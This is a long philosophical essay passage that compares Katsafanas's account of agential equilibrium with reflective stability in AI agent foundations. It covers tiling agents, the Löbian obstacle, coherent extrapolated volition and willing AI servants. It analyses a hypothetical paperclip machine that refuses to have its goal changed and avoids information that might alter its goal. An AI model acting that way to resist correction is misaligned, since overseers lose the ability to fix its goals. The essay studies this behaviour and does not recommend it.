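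One can see a decision theory as advice for somebody already standing in front of the boxes, or as a design for an agent that will face many such situations. Some philosophers conclude that the two sides of this disagreement are answering different questions and can both be right. In the essay *Coherent Care*, Demski disagrees, partly because an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't set some of those decisions against the others. The causal agent sets its decisions against each other when, on Monday, it prevents itself from choosing as it otherwise would on Wednesday.

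He favours updateless decision theory, under which an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. This means taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The theory seems odder in another case that Demski and colleagues describe. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. You know the coin has landed heads, so paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a plan to pay was worth $45 on average and a plan to refuse was worth nothing, so under updateless decision theory you should pay.

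An updateless agent therefore seems not to need to bind itself in advance. But it has to judge its plans by some prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it learned anything, and Demski admits it is unclear what these would be for a real agent. Causal decision theory requires only the agent's present beliefs, including its beliefs about causes.

### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

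An agent might have a stable goal and still be unable to hand its work over to a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors like themselves. These agents act only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action will serve their goal.

Suppose the paperclip machine works like this. Before building a faster successor with the same goal, axioms and rule about proof, it has to prove that doing so will be good for paperclips. It can't check the successor's future decisions one by one, because the successor is useful only if it works out things that the machine hasn't. So it has to rely on a general argument that the successor will act only after proving from the shared axioms that the action serves the goal, and therefore that all of the successor's actions will serve the goal.

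The last step requires the machine to prove that whatever its axioms prove is true. For every statement φ, it needs to prove:

If the axioms prove φ, then φ is true.

No consistent agent of this kind can prove this sentence for every φ. If φ is "0 = 1", which is false, the sentence amounts to saying that the axioms don't prove 0 = 1, and so are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this to every φ by showing that such axioms prove "if the axioms prove φ, then φ is true" only when they also prove φ itself. The machine can therefore vouch for a particular conclusion of its successor's only if it could prove that conclusion anyway, so it can't vouch for all of them in advance. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability the Löbian obstacle.

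The machine can trust a successor with weaker axioms. If its own axioms are the successor's plus the statement that whatever those axioms prove is true, it can prove what it needs. But the successor could then trust only a machine with still weaker axioms, and the axioms would weaken with each generation until eventually one could not trust any successor.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named reasoning about a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent has to reason about such a successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but considered agents that did the best available model of how an agent could trust its successor. Critics have doubted that the limits of formal proof would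 matter in practice, since programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for every program.

The main recent work avoids the obstacle by giving up proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch the mathematics of the first results of this kind for updateless decision theory. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join his project, Demski apparently wrote that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because probabilistic results could be strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

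Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. In a fair problem the two do equally well, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single decision has no later self to trust.

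The more interesting theorem is about an updateless agent that decides what to do in each situation separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice was probably red, it presses red, so it may press red both times and get only $5. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it always pressed green. So the theorem has to assume that the agent doesn't face problems like this.

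It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They consider the assumption a weakness because it almost removes the uncertainty about the later self that made trust a problem. They also allow each self-modification to change the agent's response to only one situation.

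*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, relaxes the assumption about chess moves. The error in the conclusion is at most the error in the agent's estimate, and on average it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. This is more encouraging than what Tětek and colleagues found, but the agents in their model do not learn to estimate better. The result still requires either a condition on how the agent's choices in different situations depend on one another, or an agent that deliberately explores its environment.

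These theorems are far from showing how to build a trustworthy system, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski worked on the project with four mentees in 2025, and the group kept meeting weekly afterwards. *Abram Demski*, his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, says that his newer research aims to model two reasoners with limited time to think, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and to work out when one should trust the other.

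### Why many different goals are stable

The paperclip machine refuses to become a staple machine. If the engineer had built a staple machine and offered to make it count paperclips, that machine would also have refused, because its utility function would assign 20 million to staying the same and 0 to changing. Each refusal is correct by the machine's own utility function, and neither function is more stable than the other.

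Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, makes the same point with Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. He keeps his goal for the same reason the paperclip machine keeps its own. Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for any feature that can vary between agents while each agent wants to keep its own version.

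This matters to people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would correct its own faults. Suppose the paperclip machine misunderstands general relativity. If relativity matters to its plans, it has a reason to learn more, because the mistake could leave it with fewer paperclips, and a more intelligent machine would be more likely to notice the mistake. But caring about paperclips and not human welfare doesn't leave it with fewer paperclips, so it could understand perfectly well that its designers wanted something else and still have no reason to change. Bostrom draws a related conclusion in his orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

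Yudkowsky thinks some ways of reasoning are also reflectively stable. Updateless decision theory and "son of CDT" both seem to be, so an agent with either would not switch to the other. An agent also tends to want successors that share its prior, even if people would think that prior foolish. He therefore warns against treating reflective stability as good in itself, since it would also lead a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal.

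A similar worry arises for people who revise their morality until they no longer feel any urge to change it. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that this stopping point is "entirely self-referentially defined", because people use the morality they are revising to judge whether they have reached it. Even if they start from decent intuitions, reaching that point doesn't show that they have ended up with a decent morality.

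In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2016 article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that such features will not correct themselves. He says designers could work out the correct goals, decision theory and prior themselves, and build a system that keeps them. Or they could build a system that treats its own settings as provisional and defers to people's judgement about them, including what people would judge on reflection. He thinks the second approach is much more promising, since designers already need a system that defers to people about values. That deference would itself have to be stable, or a system that could rewrite its own code might give it up.

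## Two kinds of stability compared

The paperclip machine keeps its goal when an engineer offers to make it count staples. Claire would still approve of having stayed in to study if somebody told her exactly why she did. In both cases, an agent examines itself by standards it already has, and its approval holds up. The machine rates the staple function by its paperclip function, and Claire judges her motives by the values she had when she began studying.

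Katsafanas writes about people, while researchers in agent foundations write about idealised machines. Nobody seems to have compared his equilibrium with their reflective stability, so the comparison below rests only on each side's definitions.

Katsafanas's condition was App(*a*, *V*, *B*) and App(*a*, *V*, *M*), meaning approval given what the agent believes about her motives and also given the truth about them. We can write goal preservation in a similar way. Let *U* be the agent's present utility function and *U′* any function it could install instead. Let *W*(*U*, *U′*) be the value, judged by *U*, of the future the agent expects if it has *U′* from now on. The agent keeps its goal if

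*W*(*U*, *U*) > *W*(*U*, *U′*) for every *U′* on offer.

For the paperclip machine, the left side is 10 million and the right side is 0. The *U* that comes first in each bracket does the judging and stays the same throughout, as *V* does in Katsafanas's formula. Otherwise the two conditions have little in common:

| | Equilibrium | Goal preservation and reflective stability |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent approves of | An action | A goal, or a way of deciding |
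| What varies | What she knows about the motives behind the action | What the agent could turn itself into |
| What stays fixed | Her values when she acted, and her feelings unless they depend on a mistake | The present goal or way of deciding, and the agent's beliefs |
| Where the agent looks | Back, to what led to the action | Ahead, to what a change would lead to |
| What passing shows | That the action is her own, if Katsafanas is right | That the agent will not choose to change in that respect |

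The paperclip machine's stability depends on the effects it expects from keeping its goal, while the stability Katsafanas describes depends on the motives that led to the action. If the machine discovered that an intern had typed "paperclips" into its code as a joke, it would still keep its goal, because it would still expect to make 10 million paperclips by doing so. For Katsafanas, Sally's smugness matters because it helped get her to the soup kitchen, and it would matter just as much if the kitchen closed next week and her approval had no further effects.

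### Neither kind implies the other

Carol follows causal decision theory, so she takes both of Newcomb's boxes. She is in equilibrium, because she knows that she wants the money and how she reasons, and nothing more she could learn about her motives would make her disapprove of her choice. But her way of deciding is not reflectively stable. Before the predictor studied her, she would have taken a pill that turned her into a person who takes only one box, for the same reason that the causal agent rewrote itself on Monday.

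Carol can wish she had taken the pill and still approve of taking both boxes. She regrets having been a certain kind of reasoner when the predictor studied her, but given that she was, she thinks she was right to take both. Similarly, Sally would be embarrassed by her smugness but still approve of serving lunch. If Carol had taken the pill, she would have taken one box and approved of that, and she would have been active in that case too.

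Bill the vegan is in the opposite position. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make him indifferent to animals. Bill refuses, because he would then eat them and they would suffer. He protects his commitment for the same reason the machine protects its goal. But he would disown his veganism if he knew it came from rivalry with his brother, so he is not in equilibrium.

Researchers in agent foundations could object that Bill is a poor example, since they usually have in mind an agent that can read its own code. If Bill could read his, he would stop protecting his veganism. The objection is fair, but when an agent has complete self-knowledge, Katsafanas's test adds almost nothing to the agent's approval. If the agent's beliefs about its motives are already true and complete, then *B* and *M* are the same, so App(*a*, *V*, *B*) and App(*a*, *V*, *M*) are too, and every action the agent approves of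 counts as its own.

The paperclip machine hardly needs self-knowledge to pass. Suppose it reasons perfectly and approves of an action when it expects that nothing else would lead to more paperclips. Its utility function depends only on the number of paperclips, so learning why it ordered a ton of steel would not change how it rates the order. The staple machine would pass as easily, and so would a machine that tried to cause as many deaths as possible.

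A machine that reasoned less well could fail the test. If a liking for one steel supplier made that supplier's quotes look lower than they were, the machine would stop approving of its order once it learned this, since the order would leave it with fewer paperclips. But it could fail only because a motive had led it to miscount. Amy, by contrast, would think it wrong to shout at someone out of hunger even if the shouting got the pan washed. People have standards for their motives as well as for results, and most of the interesting verdicts of Katsafanas's test come from those standards. One could build a machine with such standards, for instance by making its utility function count only the lunches it served out of pure concern. It could then fail in the way Ruth does.

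### Facts an agent has reason to avoid

An ideal maximiser has no reason to avoid free information, at least if nobody else reacts to what it knows. Facts can't change its utility function, and it can ignore any that don't help. But what people read and hear can change what they care about. The same might be true of a machine whose goal was spread through the rest of its workings instead of written down in one place.

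Suppose the paperclip machine is of this second sort. An engineer offers it a long report on the factory that would let it make 10.5 million paperclips instead of 10 million, but with probability *p*, reading the report would change its goal to making only staples. By its present function, reading is worth (1 − *p*) × 10.5 million, so it should read only if *p* is below about 4.8%. It makes no difference whether the report would change its goal by a trick or by a good argument, because it would lose the paperclips either way.

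Now suppose Bill's sister finds the diaries he kept in the year he became a vegan and tells him that he would probably give up veganism if he read them. If Bill only wants to protect his commitment, he has a reason not to read them, since animals will suffer if he goes back to eating meat. If he aims at activity, he has a reason to read them. If reading the diaries would end his approval, he is already passive in being a vegan, and avoiding them would preserve his approval without making it stable. Reading them can still change what he does over the next ten years. He might give up veganism, or he might start again for the animals' sake, as people sometimes do with a habit they picked up for a bad reason.

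Other reasons can outweigh this reason to read the diaries, which is also narrower than a reason to be open-minded. Suppose Bill's sister offers him a brilliant book in praise of hunting that has converted most of its readers. The book contains nothing about his motives, and Katsafanas's test keeps his present values fixed, so the aim of activity gives him no reason to read it. Protecting his goals is still a reason not to read it.

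The conflict over the diaries partly disappears if we count all of Bill's values among his goals. He already thinks that nobody should take up a cause to spite their own brother, and he would be applying that value if the diaries led him to stop. Reading them would then serve one of his goals but somewhat hinder another. The paperclip machine can't be in this position, since it has only one goal and no opinion about why it should have it.

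### What people would want if they knew more

Some proposals for what a powerful AI should aim at combine the two kinds of stability. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such a system should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. It should act only where those wishes agree strongly enough.

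To explain what he means by a person's volition, Yudkowsky describes a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, the man wants box B. For Katsafanas, this kind of mistake doesn't affect whether an action is the agent's own, just as Dan's didn't when he teased a friend without knowing about her accident. The man was right about his motives even though he was wrong about the boxes, so asking for box A was his own doing.

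The man's other mistake is closer to Katsafanas's concerns. He decides to murder Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. This is a rationalisation, and his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. This is a clear case of disequilibrium, since his approval depends on a false belief about his motive, and he would condemn his real motive by the values he already has.

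Yudkowsky agrees that the man doesn't really want to kill Steve, but for a different reason. The man hopes to be free of hatred one day, and Yudkowsky concludes that he would repudiate the killing as his hatred faded. This method could exclude a killing that Katsafanas would count as the man's own. Suppose instead that the man knows he hates Steve and thinks revenge is justified, but wishes he were the sort of person who could let things go. Learning about his motives would not change his approval of the killing, so he is in equilibrium, but becoming the person he wishes he were would change it. The two views differ here because Yudkowsky lets the man's values move towards those he would like to have, while Katsafanas keeps them fixed.

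Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely modify themselves, this man's regret would seem as simple as regretting the wrong box. Self-modification also matters for Katsafanas's argument that reflecting on a motive does not suspend its influence, because that argument rests partly on experiments with human beings. A person who discovers her jealousy still has to judge the phone call while she is jealous. An agent that could edit itself might find the jealousy, switch it off, and look at the phone call again. Something like Suspension could therefore be true of such an agent even though it is false of us. But the agent's jealousy might still influence its decision about whether to switch the jealousy off.

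*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky edited with others, makes the overlap explicit in a later restatement of the proposal. It adds the condition that we "knew ourselves perfectly" and were better able to control or modify ourselves. Self-knowledge is one of several improvements in this version, whereas in Katsafanas's test it is the only one.

The 2004 proposal also involves a kind of stability in the machine itself. Yudkowsky treats keeping a goal intact in a system that modifies itself as a separate technical problem, to be solved before anyone chooses the goal. But he wants the system to count a person's desire only if she would want it to, and to be able to rewrite or replace its whole method if people's improved wishes called for that. The machine would have to preserve its deference to what people would want, and nearly everything else would come from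 people's examination of themselves.

In Yudkowsky's plan, it matters how far the imagined person is from the real one. He calls the distance short if the real person would readily agree with her improved wishes once somebody explained them, and long if she would find them incomprehensible. He thinks a friend should not act on your behalf beyond the short distance. He would also let distant versions of us forbid things more easily than command them. If our very distant selves would probably value cheesecake highly, for reasons we can't grasp, that may be no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. In most of Katsafanas's cases the distance is short. Tom, for example, would need little explanation to see why his dislike of an employee should not have decided her promotion.

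### Too many ideal selves

According to idealising subjectivism, something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after suitable idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that this view produces too many ideal selves to guide anyone's choices.

Suppose, for example, that Claire could spend ten years in a monastery and then ten in politics, or do the same in reverse order. She might learn the same facts either way but end up with different values, and both women would be well-informed versions of her. We can't choose between them by asking which has the right values, because on this view the right values are whatever the right process leads to.

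We could ask Claire which process she prefers, but she may be torn or making a mistake that she would recognise later. If we ask an idealised Claire instead, we first have to decide which one, and each would probably recommend the process that produced her. Even a Claire whom hypnotists had taught to love paperclips might praise hypnosis for showing her how much paperclips matter. Her endorsement would be worth as little as the paperclip machine's preference for its own goal, and for the same reason.

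Katsafanas avoids most of this trouble because he needs a much smaller change. He imagines Claire with the values she had, but knowing more about her motives. What she would think may be somewhat indeterminate, but that description fits roughly one woman. Because he keeps her values fixed, however, he has no way to criticise them. The contented anorectic passes his test because her values have already changed, and someone who hoped that idealisation would correct those values can't agree to keep them fixed.

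Knowing what an ideal self would want also leaves a person with something to decide. Suppose an adviser whom Claire trusts tells her that a much better-informed version of her would devote her life to a project that neither Claire nor the adviser can explain. If she takes it up out of trust, and would still approve if she knew that trust was her motive, she is active by Katsafanas's test. Horne's problem arises before she takes up the project, because a different ideal Claire might favour a different one, and trusting the adviser doesn't settle which ideal self to follow.

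### Agents built to approve

Some agents might pass both tests because their makers designed them to. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) imagines robots as intelligent as people that find the smell of clean laundry immensely rewarding and come to your home hoping to do some. He argues that building and employing such robots would be permissible, provided they had these desires from the start. He grants that it would be wrong to give servile desires to someone who already existed and would have objected.

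Petersen thinks his robots are not slaves, because slaves work against their will. He compares them to retrievers, which obviously enjoy fetching because people bred them to. If a retriever became far more intelligent but still loved fetching, letting it fetch would not obviously become wrong. Human desires also depend largely on how humans are made. A robot might find our enjoyment of tea as odd as we find a passion for laundry.

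Katsafanas's account supports part of this. The laundry robot may know that it washes clothes because it loves clean clothes, and that engineers gave it this love. It still approves of washing them, so the washing is its own doing. The engineers' plans are not among its motives, so they would not affect the test even if the robot had never heard of them. The robot would also refuse to let anyone remove its love of clean clothes, because fewer clothes would then get washed.

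Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating willing servants would impair the servants' autonomy. He imagines AI systems that matter morally for their own sake and are about as sophisticated as human beings. They enjoy serving, can leave whenever they like, and never do anything immoral. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, and all their desires are connected with service. These conditions remove most of the usual objections to servitude, so Bales can ask whether anything is still wrong.

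One of Bales's complaints is about what the servants want. The laundry robot wants clean laundry for its own sake, but a robot butler might want whatever its owner wants. It irons a shirt because she would like it ironed, and if she changed her mind, it would be just as willing to leave the shirt creased. Bales calls such desires derivative and thinks an agent that always checks what somebody else wants hardly governs itself. He compares the butler to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect, but she presumably still has some wishes of her own, whereas the butler has none.

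The butler passes Katsafanas's test because it knows that it irons to please its owner and approves of doing so. But its only value is that its owner should have what she wants, so App(*a*, *V*, *M*) is true exactly when she wants *a*. If agential activity is the agent's own contribution to producing an action, the butler seems to contribute very little, and the test can't detect this. Katsafanas could answer that the butler still has to work out how to get the shirt flat, and that a monk can make obedience his own project. But a monk has usually weighed obedience against other things he cares about, and the butler has nothing to weigh it against. This looks like a harder case for Katsafanas than Beth's, because the problem comes from the structure of the butler's values, whatever their history.

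The other complaint does concern history. Bales grants that everybody's desires have outside causes, and doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him. He objects when makers give a being its desires because those desires suit them. His preferred explanation is that makers fail to respect a being's agency when they direct it so closely toward their own wishes. Evolution can't show anyone disrespect, so our natural desires raise no such problem. A butler created by cosmic accident would presumably escape this complaint, though not the complaint about its derivative desires. Katsafanas gives the accidental butler and the manufactured one the same verdict. He seems right about who is doing the ironing, but somebody may still have wronged the manufactured butler.

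Bales also considers an explanation from Mele, that makers compel a being to have a desire if they implant it so deeply that the being can't shed it. People may be born with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they have many others. The butler has only the desire to serve, and nothing in it would ever lead it to change. On this explanation, a goal that a being will never give up is a sign of compulsion if it is the being's only goal. That is awkward for anyone who wants to build an AI system with a single, reflectively stable goal. Bales notes that the goal needn't be servile, so a machine that could only ever care about human welfare would be in the same position. Makers might avoid this by giving a system a broader range of desires, many of which it could shed.

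Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, go further, wanting human-grade AI to be free to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They worry especially about systems that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. An agent that only protected its goals would have a reason not to use this freedom, since exploring might lead it to care about something else. The aim of activity would not give it a reason to explore either, because looking into one's motives is different from trying out new values.

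A robot servant can fail Katsafanas's test if its makers are devious. Suppose they build it to value thinking for itself, but also give it a hidden wish to please that makes its owner's opinions look right. When it agrees with her about which roofer to hire, it believes it has compared the quotes on their merits. It would be horrified to learn that its wish to please had swayed it, so it is passive. But its makers could get it to pass the test by removing its love of independence and leaving the wish to please. An agent that will always be in equilibrium is easier to build if it has very few standards.

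Whether it is permissible to build willing servants depends on more than their activity. Petersen says that a laundry robot has no better life to lose, since the alternative is a different robot, such as one that loves philosophy, or no robot at all. Bales replies that an action can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, might act wrongly but do her no harm on balance. In Gregory Kavka's more serious example, a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life. Bales admits that he may be relying too much on human cases, and that AI systems may need different things for autonomy than people do.

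### Which goals the aim rules out

Katsafanas claims that every reflective action aims at equilibrium. This might seem to threaten Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary more or less independently. If Katsafanas is right, a machine intelligent enough to reflect would have at least one aim that nobody chose for it.

The two claims are about different things, since an agent can be very good at finding means to its ends without deliberating in Katsafanas's sense. But suppose the paperclip machine does deliberate, and treats its conclusions as settling what it will do. If Katsafanas is right, it aims at approval that would survive knowledge of its motives, as well as at paperclips. No machine that deliberates this way could then aim only at paperclips. This would be a small exception to the orthogonality thesis, and it would hardly affect paperclip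 production, because the machine achieves the extra aim whenever its reasoning is sound.

An agent can also have an aim and fail to achieve it, so the aim of activity makes no goal impossible. At most it gives an agent a reason not to pursue goals that the agent could pursue only in disequilibrium. Bill's veganism and the killing of Steve are examples. The aim counts against the combination of a goal, the motives behind it, and values that condemn those motives, rather than against the goal alone. Someone else could be a vegan for the animals' sake, and a man who thought hatred an excellent reason for murder could kill Steve in equilibrium.

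The aim seems to exclude few goals, if any, by their content alone. One candidate is the goal of doing only things that you would disapprove of if you knew all your motives. If an agent with only this goal learned all its motives for an action, it should approve of the action if it now disapproved of it, and disapprove if it now approved, so no approval of its actions could be stable.

A machine whose final goal was to avoid learning its own motives would not have this difficulty. It would hate to learn them, but even after learning them it could still approve of whatever it had done. The aim of activity would give it a reason to look into its motives, but its goal would probably outweigh that reason.

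The aim of agential activity rules out almost none of what worries people about the orthogonality thesis. A machine that tried to cause as many deaths as possible, and knew exactly why, would be as active as one that tried to feed as many people as possible. The aim can threaten more of an agent's projects the more standards the agent has for its own motives, so it puts more pressure on Bill than on either machine. Will to power, which Katsafanas uses to assess values, might not help, because he derives it from human drives and a machine need not have any. If the paperclip machine did have will to power, it might look for harder ways to make paperclips.
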